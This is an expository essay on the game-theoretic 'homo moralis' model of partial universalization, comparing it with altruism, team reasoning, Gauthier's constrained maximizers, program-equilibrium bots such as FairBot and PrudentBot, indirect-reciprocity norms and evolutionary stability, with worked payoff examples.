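Homo moralis treats cooperators and defectors alike in the two-player dilemma because defecting gains her exactly 1 against either. If the gain depends on the partner, so does the weight on universalization above which she cooperates, and she has two thresholds.

Suppose that a cooperator who meets a defector loses 4 instead of 1. Defecting still gains 1 against a cooperator but now gains 4 against a defector, so an agent cooperates with a cooperator if κ is above ½ and with a defector only if κ is above ⅘. An agent with a κ between the two cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors, which is what a universalizer who fears exploitation would want.

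If she doesn't know whom she is facing, she is protected in only part of that range. With a κ of 0.6, she cooperates only when she expects more than 83% of her partners to cooperate. A cooperator breaks even at 80%, so she avoids an absolute loss. With a κ of 0.7, she cooperates when she expects more than 56% to do so. If 60% cooperate, she averages −1, compared with 0 in an all-selfish population.

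With other payoffs, she discriminates in the wrong direction. If the loss is 1 again but the reward for defecting on a cooperator rises from 2 to 4, defecting gains 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the thresholds for κ are ¾ and ½. An agent with a κ of 0.6 therefore defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors. Letting her randomize narrows the gap, but she still cooperates with a defector 58% of the time and with a cooperator only 25% of the time.

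An experiment by Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre can be used to check the model. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player gained €5 by defecting, whatever the other player did, and mutual cooperation paid each player €4 more than mutual defection. If each extra euro matters equally to people, homo moralis should cooperate when κ is above 5/9, and knowing the other player's choice should make no difference. But participants cooperated more often when they knew that the other player was cooperating, so something besides partial universalizing must have influenced them.

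The 28% who cooperated without knowing this are also hard to explain. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) cites laboratory estimates of κ with a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so a κ of 5/9 is about three standard deviations above the mean. Most of those who cooperated probably had other motives as well, such as concern for the other player.

### More than two players

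In Alger and Weibull's model, when the types of the other members of a larger group are independent of one another, homo moralis imagines that each of them independently switches to her action with probability κ. She then maximizes her expected payoff in that imagined group. Another possible rule would weigh her actual payoff against her payoff if everyone acted as she does.

The two rules agree when her payoff changes in proportion to what the others do, as in the flood-wall game and on the commons. They can differ a great deal when a task needs everyone. Suppose ten hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, each then gets 4, and a hare is worth 3. If the other nine hunt hare, an agent who averages the two payoffs hunts stag when κ is above 0.75. An agent who imagines each of the other nine switching to stag independently with probability κ needs a κ above 0.97, because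 all nine have to switch.

In the ten-person public good, a person who puts weight κ on universalization expects 9κ of the other nine to match any extra unit she gives, so she gives 1 + 9κ, whatever the others actually do. With a κ of ½ she gives 5.5. If all ten people are like her, each gets 39.9, compared with 50 for full universalizers and 9.5 for selfish people. If she is the only one, she gets −0.6, while a lone full universalizer gets −31. Half the weight therefore brings three quarters of the gain from cooperation, with a quarter of the loss if she is the only one. She avoids an absolute loss, meaning a payoff below 9.5, once more than 1 + 4.5κ people, including her, share her weight. That takes four people when κ is ½ and six when everyone who universalizes does so fully.

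Partial weight helps much less on the four-user commons. Suppose one user takes x and the other three take a total of Z. She imagines them taking 3κx + (1 − κ)Z, so her best choice is x = (20 − (1 − κ)Z)/(2 + 6κ). If all four users have the same κ, each takes 20/(5 + 3κ). Alger and Weibull's general condition gives the same answer. Under that condition, the marginal effect of her own action on her payoff plus κ times the combined marginal effect of the others' actions on it equals zero.

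| κ | Each earns if all four have this κ | She earns if the other three are selfish | Each selfish user then earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 18.5 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 23.7 | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| 1 | 25 | 10.9 | 19.1 |

With a κ of ½, a group gets about 85% of the gain from full universalizing, but a lone agent also suffers about 85% of the loss. Even with a κ of 0.1, she loses 2, compared with 5.1 for a full universalizer.

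Even a small weight on universalization noticeably lowers the agent's payoff on the commons, because free-riders take more when she takes less. If the other three kept taking 4 each, taking slightly less than 4 would barely lower her payoff, since 4 is her best reply. But they take three quarters of whatever she leaves, so each of the first units she gives up lowers her payoff by about 3. In the flood-wall game nobody reacts, and a small extra contribution barely lowers her payoff.

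She also takes less when others free-ride, because their extra harvest makes her own fishing less rewarding. If κ is ½ and the others take one more unit in total, she takes 0.1 less. A selfish user would take half a unit less, and a full universalizer would not change her take. Three agents with a κ of ½ facing one free-rider earn 16.3 each, a little more than they would in an all-selfish group, and the free-rider earns 32.7. Three full universalizers facing one free-rider earn 15.6 each.

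### Is she just an altruist?

An altruist also mixes her own payoff with something else, the payoffs of other people. If she gives the other player's payoff a weight of α in the two-player dilemma, she cooperates when α is above ½, whatever the other player does. In the flood-wall game she gives 1 + 9α. In both games she makes the same choices as a homo moralis with the same weight.

Laslier (2021), in *Universalization and altruism*, finds a more general connection in games with two roles, where each player chooses a plan for both roles before learning which one she will have. A partial universalizer gives a weight of κ to the case where the other player follows her plan too. When she plans for the first role, she has to consider that she may end up in the second role, facing her own plan, so she gives the other role's payoff a weight of κ. Any plan that partial universalizers would all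 stick to is therefore also an equilibrium among altruists whose α equals κ.

The reverse does not hold, because a universalizer also considers changing both parts of her plan at once. In Laslier's example of a dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2.5 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium among altruists when α is at least ¼, and among universalizers when κ is at least ⅓. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium among altruists until α exceeds ⅔, but among universalizers only until κ exceeds ½, so altruists can get stuck in it at weights where universalizers would not.

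In the stag hunt, if both players hunt hare, an altruist never switches to stag on her own, even if she cares about her partner as much as herself, because switching would lower her payoff by 3 and leave his unchanged. Homo moralis switches when κ is above ¾. Alger and Weibull (2017) likewise find, in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, that morality can eliminate socially inefficient equilibria in coordination games and altruism cannot. But with κ that high, homo moralis also hunts stag when her partner will always hunt hare, and she gets nothing.

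On the commons, the altruist fares worse than homo moralis among free-riders. Among three selfish neighbours, an α of ½ is enough to make her take nothing, as a cooperator who maximized total earnings would. Each unit she took would reduce the value of the 15 units they take, and she counts half of that loss. She earns 0, while a homo moralis with a κ of ½ earns 11.7. Altruists help free-riders because they value the free-riders' gains, whereas homo moralis helps them only as a side effect.

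### What her choices reveal

If homo moralis cooperates with a defector when κ is 0.6, her payoff is −1 but her utility is 0.2, compared with 0 for defecting. She has chosen well by her own standard, so whether she has lost anything depends on whether we should measure loss by her preferences or by her payoffs.

In *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (2024), Enrico Mattia Salonia lists axioms, or conditions on how a person ranks actions, and argues that they hold exactly when she has homo moralis preferences. One is that she is indifferent between two actions if they lead to the same actual results and would also lead to the same results if universalized. Another is that if two actions have the same actual results, she prefers the one with the better universalized result.

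The second condition suggests a way to detect partial universalizing, which an example of Salonia's can illustrate. Two players choose left, middle or right. Each gets 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right, and otherwise both get 0. Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to choose left or middle. Left and right then each give her a 50% chance of getting 1, so a selfish optimizer is indifferent between them. Anyone with a κ above 0 prefers left, because both players get 1 if they both choose left and 0 if they both choose right.

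If she instead thinks the other player will choose middle or right, left is certain to bring her nothing, while either of the other actions gives her a half chance of 1. She still chooses left if κ is above ⅓. In material terms, she chose a half chance of 1 over nothing in the earlier case and nothing over a half chance of 1 in this one, and no consistent ranking of material results can explain both choices. Salonia concludes that material payoffs are the wrong measure of how well such a person is doing, a criticism he directs at Roemer. Material payoffs still matter because they determine how many fish she has to eat and, where people copy whoever earns most, whether anyone copies her.

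The example also shows that giving universalization partial weight does not determine which actions count as the same. If we swap the names "middle" and "right" for one player, two players who choose the same name always get 1, and the odd behaviour disappears.

Salonia's (2025) revision of *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* restricts the independence axiom assumed in the 2024 version. Under that axiom, someone who is indifferent between two options stays indifferent when each is mixed in equal proportion with a third. Universalizers can violate this. In the dilemma where defecting on a cooperator yields 4, a full universalizer is indifferent between always cooperating and tossing a fair coin, since either would bring everyone 1 on average if everyone did the same. If each option is mixed half and half with always cooperating, the first still brings 1, but the second becomes cooperating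 three quarters of the time, which brings 1.125. The revised version therefore requires independence only among actions that have the same universalized counterpart. It also keeps universalizing separate from concern for others, so a person can have both.

### Groups whose members have different weights

Real groups contain people with many different values of κ, and Fosgerau and Weibull study how this affects a shared environment. In their model, each consumer decides whether to buy a good whose production or use harms everyone equally. In a large population without taxes, a consumer buys the good if its value to her exceeds the price by more than κ times the harm it causes. A selfish consumer buys it whenever it is worth more to her than its price. Moral consumers lose something by not buying, and Fosgerau and Weibull call this loss the "cost of being moral".

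When harm grows in proportion to purchases, how much each consumer buys doesn't depend on what the others do, so free-riders don't make her hold back any less or any more. When each further purchase does more harm than the last, she buys less as others buy more, because she expects her own purchases to do more harm. She therefore partly makes up for the free-riders, as on the commons.

The spread of κ matters as well as its average. Fosgerau and Weibull prove that, if high valuations of the good are rarer than low ones, a population with mixed values of κ buys more and does more harm than one in which everyone has the average κ. For example, suppose valuations are exponentially distributed with a mean equal to the harm done by one unit. If everyone has a κ of ½, purchases are 39% lower than in an all-selfish population. If half the population has a κ of 1 and the other half a κ of 0, they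 are only 32% lower.

The result is similar in the commons. Four users with a κ of ½ take 12.3 in total, while two full universalizers and two selfish users take 15. In the flood-wall game, the total depends only on the average weight, so ten people with a κ of ½ build the same wall as five universalizers and five free-riders. But everyone with a κ of ½ gets 39.9, while in the mixed group the universalizers get 5 each and the free-riders get 54.5 each.

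A person who knows how many others share her outlook could base her weight on that number. If four of the ten people building the flood wall universalize, each of them has three fellow universalizers among the other nine. With a κ of 3/9, each gives 4, which is what she would give if she counted only her co-movers. Fosgerau and Weibull note a parallel in a recent model of carbon taxes, in which socially responsible consumers follow the rule that is best for their own group. When harm is proportional to purchases, these consumers behave like homo moralis with a κ equal to their share of the population. On the commons the two approaches give different results, since two universalizers with a κ of ⅓ take 2.9 each and two co-movers take 2.5 each.

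A tax can remove the moral consumers' disadvantage if it equals the harm each unit does, the government returns the revenue equally to everyone, and consumers know this. Each purchase then brings other people tax revenue equal to the harm it does them, so universalizing no longer gives consumers a reason to hold back. Everyone follows the same rule whatever their κ, and nobody free-rides on anyone else's restraint. But if consumers don't know that the money comes back, the moral ones pay the tax and still hold back, and no single tax rate can make people with different weights buy the right amount.

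## Can a universalizer cooperate only with those who would cooperate back?

In the two-player dilemma, a partial universalizer cooperates with everybody or with nobody unless her rule depends on facts about the other players. The rule might tell her to cooperate when the share of people who cooperate is large enough, which she may know only roughly, or it might depend on something she learns about the person she is facing. Absurd conditional rules pass the universalizing test as easily as sensible ones, so people who have proposed conditional rules have mostly defended them by the payoffs they produce.

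### Cooperating when enough others will

The game theorist Michael Bacharach used *team reasoning* to deal with unknown partners. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of actions would be best for the team, and does her part in it. Gold's *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (2014) explains how Bacharach allowed for people who do not reason this way.

Bacharach thought that whether a person cooperates depends on how she sees the game. According to Gold and Sugden's *Theories of Team Agency* (2007), he compared the prisoner's dilemma to the drawing that some people see as a duck and others as a rabbit. A player may notice that both would gain from cooperating and see a problem "for us", or she may notice that the other could double-cross her, see a problem "for me", and defect. Bacharach called the probability that a player sees a problem "for us" ω (omega).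 A *circumspect* team reasoner knows ω and asks which rule would be best if only the team reasoners followed it. Bacharach assumed that seeing the game as a shared problem also gives a person a sense of how likely others are to see it that way.

The answer depends on what she counts as best. If she wants the highest total payoff for the pair, she always cooperates in the two-player dilemma, because cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The pair's expected total is 2ω if team reasoners follow this rule, compared with 0 if they defect. But when ω is 0.1, she averages −0.8 and the free-riders average 0.2.

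A universalizer can instead ask which rule would give universalizers the highest payoff. Someone who always cooperates breaks even when half of her partners defect, so she should cooperate only when ω is above ½. This rule keeps her from losing on average, but when she cooperates she still earns 1 less than the free-riders.

Even a rule that maximizes the pair's total can have a threshold if the loss from being exploited is large enough. If a cooperator loses 4 instead of 1 when she meets a defector, one-sided cooperation lowers the total by 2. Cooperating then raises the expected total only when ω is above ⅔, and universalizers themselves gain only when ω is above ⅘. Between those values, cooperators lose on average even though the expected total rises. At 0.7, each cooperator averages −0.5 and each free-rider averages 1.4.

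Bacharach left open how a team would rank one-sided cooperation. He allowed that a team's goal might leave some members worse off, and Gold notes that he hoped this would explain why members of nationalist movements are ready to die for their cause. The economist Robert Sugden thinks instead that team reasoning should benefit everyone who takes part, so in his version nobody acts on it without reason to believe that the others will too. People might get that assurance from public promises or from long experience of how others behave. Gold adds that assurance is not enough, since a person certain that everyone else will cooperate still has to decide whether she wants to reason as a member of the team.

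Bacharach offered his model to explain why so many people cooperate in the laboratory. Gold and Sugden put the share at 40 to 50% in anonymous one-off dilemmas played for money. In the two-player dilemma, someone looking after her own payoff would need better odds than these. In Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's experiment, she would need ω above 5/9, about twice the share of participants who cooperated without knowing the other player's choice. Either the cooperators overestimated how likely others were to cooperate, or they cared about something besides how universalizers fare.

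In games with a wide range of actions, the universalizer can adjust how much she gives. In the ten-person public good, a universalizer who expects each of the other nine to universalize with probability ω should give 1 + 9ω to maximize universalizers' average payoff. Her expected payoff is then 9.5 + 40.5ω², so on average she never does worse than the 9.5 she would get in an all-selfish group. Free-riders expect 9.5 + 81ω², so their expected gain over the all-selfish payoff is twice hers. If ω is ½, she expects 19.6 and they expect 29.75, but she gets −0.6 if all nine turn out to be selfish.

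### Choosing whether to universalize

Bacharach treated ω as a fact about people's psychology. In *Universalizing and The We*, the philosopher Paul Studtmann and the economist Shyam Gouri Suresh make it something that the players decide. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh (2020) add a second choice to the prisoner's dilemma. Besides cooperating or defecting, each player chooses whether to universalize. A player who universalizes experiences the payoff that she would have had if the other player had done the same as her, whatever he actually does. With the payoffs of the two-player dilemma, her choices feel like this:

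| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Universalize and cooperate** | 1 | 1 |
| **Universalize and defect** | 0 | 0 |
| **Cooperate without universalizing** | 1 | −1 |
| **Defect without universalizing** | 2 | 0 |

Studtmann and Gouri Suresh compare these feelings to guilt and forgiveness. A universalizer who defects on a cooperator gets 2 but feels as if she had 0. A universalizer who cooperates with a defector loses 1 but feels as if she had 1.

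Nobody would universalize and then defect, since universalizing and cooperating always feels better by 1. The best reply to a defector is to universalize and cooperate, and the best reply to a cooperator is to defect without universalizing. So there are two Nash equilibria in which one player universalizes and the other free-rides. Studtmann and Gouri Suresh set these aside because a moral rule should be the same for everyone. In the third equilibrium, both players universalize with the same probability p. Universalizing is worth 1 for certain and defecting is worth 2p, so players are indifferent between them only if p is ½. In general p is (R − P)/(T − P), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and T the payoff for defecting on a cooperator. So players cooperate more when they have more to gain from cooperating together and less when defecting is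 more tempting.

Studtmann and Gouri Suresh also track material payoffs. In the two-player dilemma, two players who follow this rule average 0.5 each, half of what two full universalizers get. Against an unconditional cooperator, the rule-follower averages 1.5 and her partner gets 0. Against a defector, she averages −0.5 and he gets 1. If a share ν of the population defects and the rest follow the rule, she expects (1 − 2ν)/2, compared with 1 − 2ν for a full universalizer. Both expect a loss when more than half of the people they meet are defectors, so the rule halves expected gains and losses without changing the share of defectors at which losses begin.

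The size of the loss from being exploited does not affect how often players cooperate either. A player who universalizes does not feel that loss, so it is not in the formula for p. If a cooperator loses 4 when she meets a defector, players still cooperate half of the time, and two of them now average −0.25 each, which is worse than if both had always defected. The felt payoffs also make a player respond wrongly to people she recognizes, since she does best to defect on a known cooperator and cooperate with a known defector.

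Studtmann and Gouri Suresh draw the consoling conclusion that someone who follows the rule feels the payoff for mutual cooperation whatever the other player does. Their payoffs support this only if the rule-follower assumes that the other player follows the rule too. Against someone who always defects, she feels 1 when she universalizes and 0 when she does not, so she averages ½.

### Constrained maximizers

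To do better than this, a universalizer has to tell one partner from another. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier described a *constrained maximizer*, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects on the rest. He contrasts her with the *straightforward maximizer*, a selfish optimizer. In *Which Games Should Constrained Maximizers Play?*, Morris and Ripstein (2010) describe the constrained maximizer as a new kind of agent who benefits from her moral constraint.

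A constrained maximizer does not need to universalize. Gauthier imagines a self-interested person choosing a disposition before she meets anyone, and argues that she should choose to be a constrained maximizer. A universalizer can adopt the same disposition for a different reason, since everyone would cooperate if everyone had it.

In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (2020) observes that Gauthier contrasts two arguments about people whose dispositions are visible to others. Gauthier rejects the first, in which a person treats other people's choices as fixed and finds that she does at least as well by being a straightforward maximizer, who can exploit a cooperator. He accepts the second, in which she recognizes that their choices depend on her disposition. People who can see that she would exploit them will not cooperate with her, so she has no opportunity to exploit them.

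Real people are neither transparent nor completely opaque, so Gauthier considered what happens when they can read one another only some of the time. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximizers and the rest are free-riders. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and both cooperate, and suppose both defect otherwise. Let q be the chance that a free-rider fools a constrained maximizer into cooperating.

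In the two-player dilemma, a constrained maximizer gets 1 from others of her kind with probability rp, and −1 from free-riders with probability (1 − r)q. She therefore expects rp − (1 − r)q. A free-rider gets 2 whenever he fools somebody, so he expects 2rq. She does better than he does when rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Dividing by rq and rearranging gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, the right-hand side is 3, so they must recognize one another more than three times as often as free-riders fool them. A constrained maximizer can avoid an absolute loss more easily, because she needs only rp > (1 − r)q, or equivalently p/q > (1 − r)/r.

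| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q needed to avoid an absolute loss | p/q needed to earn more than free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.11 |

Whatever their share of the population (r), constrained maximizers can do better than free-riders only if the rate at which they recognize one another (p) is more than twice the rate at which free-riders fool them (q). When they make up half the population and recognize one another 80% of the time, but free-riders fool them 40% of the time, their average payoff is 0.2 and the free-riders' is 0.4. If free-riders fool them only 20% of the time, constrained maximizers average 0.3 and free-riders 0.2.

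Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, points out a case this calculation omits: one constrained maximizer may recognize another who fails to recognize her, so she cooperates and he defects. In the two-player dilemma such mismatches do no harm on average, because the defector gains more than the cooperator loses. They matter when the exploited player loses more. If a cooperator who meets a defector loses 4, and each of two constrained maximizers independently recognizes the other 60% of the time, they average −0.12 each and would do better to always defect.

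Franssen still rejects the argument as a defence of choosing this disposition. He thinks it applies only to a single person who joins a population of people who follow rules and do not choose strategically. In the formula, r is a given number, but if everybody is choosing a disposition at once, r depends on what they all choose. When r is close to 0, no realistic skill at recognition is enough.

Gauthier also says little about how a person would acquire such a disposition and keep it. When a constrained maximizer faces someone she knows will cooperate, defecting would still bring her 1 more than cooperating. If others can see that she is tempted, they will treat her as a free-rider. But someone who only appears to be a constrained maximizer does best of all.

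Recognizing who would cooperate back also helps a universalizer less in groups than in pairs. She can defect on a free-rider she meets alone, but a flood wall she helps build protects his house too. If she knows who the other universalizers are, she can count only their contributions and her own when deciding whether to contribute. This spares her an absolute loss in the flood-wall game, but the free-riders still earn more than she does.

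In the four-user commons, a universalizer may do better if no user can see another's type. Suppose each user universalizes with probability ½, and universalizers pick the harvest that gives them the best average payoff. If types are hidden, each universalizer takes about 2.6 and expects 17.2, compared with 16 in an all-selfish group. If types are visible, universalizers who count only their co-movers expect about 15.4. Free-riders who can see how many universalizers they face take more when there is more restraint to exploit.

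### A handshake that others can copy

People often recognize one another by a sign, such as an accent or a badge. The economist Arthur Robson called such a sign a "secret handshake" in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990). In a population where everyone defects, a few newcomers could give a signal that means nothing to anyone else, cooperate with people who return it, and defect on everyone else. In the two-player dilemma, they would get 1 from one another and 0 from the rest of the population, who would get 0 from everybody. The newcomers would therefore never lose anything, however few they were.

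Someone can learn the handshake and use it to defect. Such a mimic gets 2 from each sincere signaller, who gets −1. In Gauthier's terms, constrained maximizers recognize one another exactly as often as mimics fool them, so the ratio of these rates, p/q, is 1 and the free-riders always earn more. Among people who all give the signal, a mimic earns 1 more than a sincere cooperator, just as a defector earns 1 more than an unconditional cooperator. A handshake can therefore keep mimics out only if giving it lowers their payoff by at least 1 more than it lowers a sincere cooperator's.

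In the stag hunt, copying the handshake brings no advantage. If signallers hunt stag with one another and hare with everyone else, a mimic who gives the signal and then hunts hare gets 3, while a sincere signaller gets 4. A signal that anyone could imitate is enough there, because each player only needs to know what the other will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, the signal would have to reveal something the other player wants to hide.

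### Programs that read one another

A computer program's code shows how it decides. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz uses this fact to study games in which each player, instead of choosing an action, submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then picks an action. Consider a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 1. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 0, so neither gains by changing, and mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium of a one-off dilemma.

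Istrate points out that a universalizer can protect herself in the same way. She runs the program she would like everyone to run, but only after reading the other players' programs and finding that they all run it too. A trusted mediator could also do the checking. It would run the shared program for everyone if all had agreed to it, and make the selfish choice for them if not.

This solves the handshake problem, since a mimic who copied the whole program would cooperate too. But Istrate also counts fragility among the defects of such equilibria. Two programs may do the same thing and differ only in the name of one variable, and if each cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own, they will defect on each other. Two universalizers who wrote their code separately would almost certainly end up defecting this way.

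Mihaly Barasz and colleagues found a less brittle condition in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program *FairBot* searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system is sound, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will too.

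Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot's code is enough to prove that if C has a proof, then C is true, because FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove C. So the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. Programs with different code can also cooperate this way, as long as they work on the same principle.

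The idealized FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates outright and the cooperation passes back up the chain. An unconditional defector gets only 0.1 on average, while Oesterheld's program loses 0.05. A program that cooperates with Oesterheld's gets 1.

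### Should she exploit people who cooperate with everyone?

FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, since that program's cooperation is easy to prove. Barasz and colleagues regarded this as a weakness and designed *PrudentBot* to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things about the other program, that it will cooperate with PrudentBot and that it would defect on an unconditional defector. (The second proof has to assume that the system used for the first is consistent. FairBot defects on a defector because it finds no proof that he will cooperate, and nobody can show that such a proof does not exist without assuming that the system proves no falsehoods.)

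An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition because it also cooperates with defectors. PrudentBot therefore defects against it and gets 2 instead of 1, since the unconditional cooperator would cooperate either way. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with another PrudentBot, because it would lose their cooperation if it defected. The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

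| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The unconditional cooperator in this table behaves like the simplest kind of universalizer, and PrudentBot free-rides on her. In a population of 20% universalizers, 20% defectors and 60% FairBots, the universalizers average 0.6, the defectors 0.4 and the FairBots 0.8. If PrudentBots replace the FairBots, they average 1, the defectors still average 0.4 and the universalizers fall to −0.6. A universalizer can therefore have a negative average payoff even when 80% of the population cooperates with somebody.

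The philosopher Peter Danielson had faced the same choice in *Artificial Morality* (1992), where he wrote Gauthier's agents as short computer programs and set them against one another. His *conditional cooperator* cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with her, as a constrained maximizer does. His *reciprocal cooperator* cooperates only when the other's cooperation depends on hers, so she exploits unconditional cooperators. Danielson argued that the reciprocal cooperator is the more rational of the two.

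In the two-player dilemma, a reciprocal cooperator who defects on an unconditional cooperator gains 1 more than she would by cooperating but leaves her victim 2 worse off, so it seems strange to call her moral. The universalizing test gives no reason to prefer her to a conditional cooperator, because everyone gets 1 whether all are conditional cooperators or all are reciprocal ones. A universalizer who wants to avoid exploitation needs only a rule like FairBot's, which gives defectors nothing. A better argument for defecting on unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does, is that they let defectors gain. In the population with FairBots, the defectors' payoff of 0.4 comes entirely from the universalizers.

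### Judging people by whom they help

Most people cannot read one another's reasoning, but they often know how someone has treated others. In models of *indirect reciprocity*, people earn a good or bad reputation by their conduct, and others use it to decide whether to cooperate with them. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) tested all 1,048,576 "moral systems" possible in a simple model of this kind. Each system combines one of 16 strategies, by which a person decides what to do from her own standing and her partner's, with one of 65,536 norms, by which an observer judges her from both players' standings and actions. They tested the systems in prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games (in which the best response to a defector is to cooperate).

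With small error rates, 1,024 systems stood out as both highly cooperative and hard for other strategies to invade. In all of them, people in good standing cooperate with others in good standing and defect on those in bad standing. Observers judge others by the rule they follow themselves. They give good standing to exactly those who do what the strategy prescribes, as long as the partner does too. Peña and colleagues call this consistency a "close cousin of the golden rule", and it makes these systems closer to universalizing than Gauthier's disposition is.

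Peña and colleagues then looked for cooperative systems that no other strategy could invade in any of the three types of game, assuming that people always act as they intend and that observers almost never make mistakes. They found only 256. In these, a person in bad standing must also cooperate with everyone until she regains her good standing. In the two-player dilemma, someone who has lost her standing by mistake therefore loses 1 by cooperating, her partner justly defects on her, and observers then think well of both.

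All 256 systems require observers to think badly of a person in good standing who cooperates with someone in bad standing. Without this rule, hunters in a stag hunt would gain by being lenient. A hunter who has lost his good standing makes amends by staying at his post, and a partner who stays and hunts with him gets 4, while one who punishes him by hunting hare gets 3. Under four of the eight best-known systems from earlier research, observers approve of such leniency, and Peña and colleagues show that unconditional cooperators can invade all four in stag hunts.

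The simplest universalizer would do badly under these norms. Suppose she is in good standing and meets someone in bad standing in the two-player dilemma. She cooperates, which lowers her payoff by 1, and observers put her in bad standing. Her next partner, if he is in good standing, then defects on her, so she misses the 2 she would have gained from his cooperation. Cooperating with the person in bad standing has left her 3 worse off in total. She regains good standing because she cooperated with her next partner while in bad standing, but she loses it again the next time she helps someone in bad standing.

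A universalizer could cooperate selectively by universalizing the whole system of conduct and judgment instead of the single act of cooperating. She would then cooperate only with people in good standing or when she has amends to make. But this depends on everyone holding the same opinion of each person. Peña and colleagues assume that they do, perhaps through gossip or a central authority. If people form their own opinions, two honest observers may disagree about whether a man deserved to be refused, and the one who thinks he did not will see the person who refused him as a free-rider.

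## Do universalizers survive when successful types spread?

The share of free-riders in a group can change over time, because people may copy whoever earns the most, or those who earn more may raise more children. Universalizers then become a smaller share of the group, even if they earn more than they would in an all-selfish group, because the free-riders around them earn more still.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed the standard test in 1973. It starts with a population in which everyone behaves the same way and adds a few newcomers who behave differently. The established behaviour is *evolutionarily stable* if the newcomers earn less than everyone else whenever they are rare enough. Defecting is stable in the two-player dilemma, because a lone cooperator among defectors gets −1 while the defectors get 0. Always cooperating is not stable, because a lone defector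 among cooperators gets 2 while the cooperators get 1. In the stag hunt both behaviours are stable, because a rare newcomer of either type does not match the people she meets.

### Strangers who meet at random

Curry and Roemer applied this test to ways of deciding rather than actions. Everyone in their model cares only about their own payoff, and people differ only in whether they universalize or optimize selfishly. In each period, people from a large population meet in random pairs, and the type with the higher average payoff becomes more common. The results are the same whether people are born with their type or learn it from experience.

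In this model, a universalizer defects if she knows her partner is selfish. Suppose a quarter of the population is selfish and everyone can see everyone else's type. In the two-player dilemma, a universalizer gets 1 with another universalizer and 0 with a selfish partner, so she averages 0.75. A selfish optimizer gets 0 with everybody, whatever the share of selfish people, so universalizers can spread even from very small numbers.

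Now suppose types are hidden. The universalizer knows that a share ν of the population is selfish, but not whether her partner is. She expects selfish partners to defect and universalizing partners to cooperate with the same probability p that she chooses. Her expected payoff is (1 − ν)p − νp, or (1 − 2ν)p. When ν is a quarter, this is largest at p = 1, so she always cooperates. She averages 0.5 and selfish optimizers average 1.5, so the selfish share grows.

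Once more than half of the population is selfish, (1 − 2ν)p is negative for any p above 0, so the universalizers defect too. Everyone then gets 0, and neither type grows any further. Curry and Roemer say that selfish players drive hidden universalizers to extinction unless the universalizers behave exactly as selfish players do. That exception applies in this dilemma, so about half of the population still universalizes in the end, but nobody cooperates. The simplest universalizer, who always cooperates, would die out because she earns 1 less than a selfish player whatever the share of each type.

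Selfishness spreads much faster when types are hidden than universalizing does when types are visible. Suppose each person leaves copies of herself in proportion to 10 plus her payoff. If types are hidden, selfish newcomers who start at 1% of a universalizing population grow to half of it in about fifty generations. Universalizers who start at 1% of a selfish population need about a thousand generations to reach half, even when types are visible, because at first they almost never meet one another.

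Curry and Roemer find the same pattern in a game where a coin toss decides which of two players divides a sum of 1. A selfish player keeps everything. Two universalizers who recognize each other split it equally, which both prefer to an all-or-nothing gamble if each extra bit of money matters less than the last. Suppose players value an amount at its square root. Two universalizers then average 0.71 and two selfish players 0.5. If a quarter of the population is selfish and types are hidden, a universalizer who wins the toss keeps 0.64. On average, universalizers get 0.625 and selfish players 0.725. Both types do better than they would in an all-selfish population, but the selfish type still spreads.

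### Meeting your own kind more often than chance

Random pairing is a strong assumption. People mostly deal with others who live nearby, speak their language and move in similar social circles, and children tend to grow up near the people whose values they learn. Alger and Weibull allow for this with an *index of assortativity*, σ (sigma). It is the chance that a person of the established type meets her own type, minus the chance that a newcomer meets the established type, when newcomers are very rare. The index is 0 when meetings are random and 1 when people meet only their own type. For any σ above 0, even a very rare newcomer has some chance of meeting another like herself.

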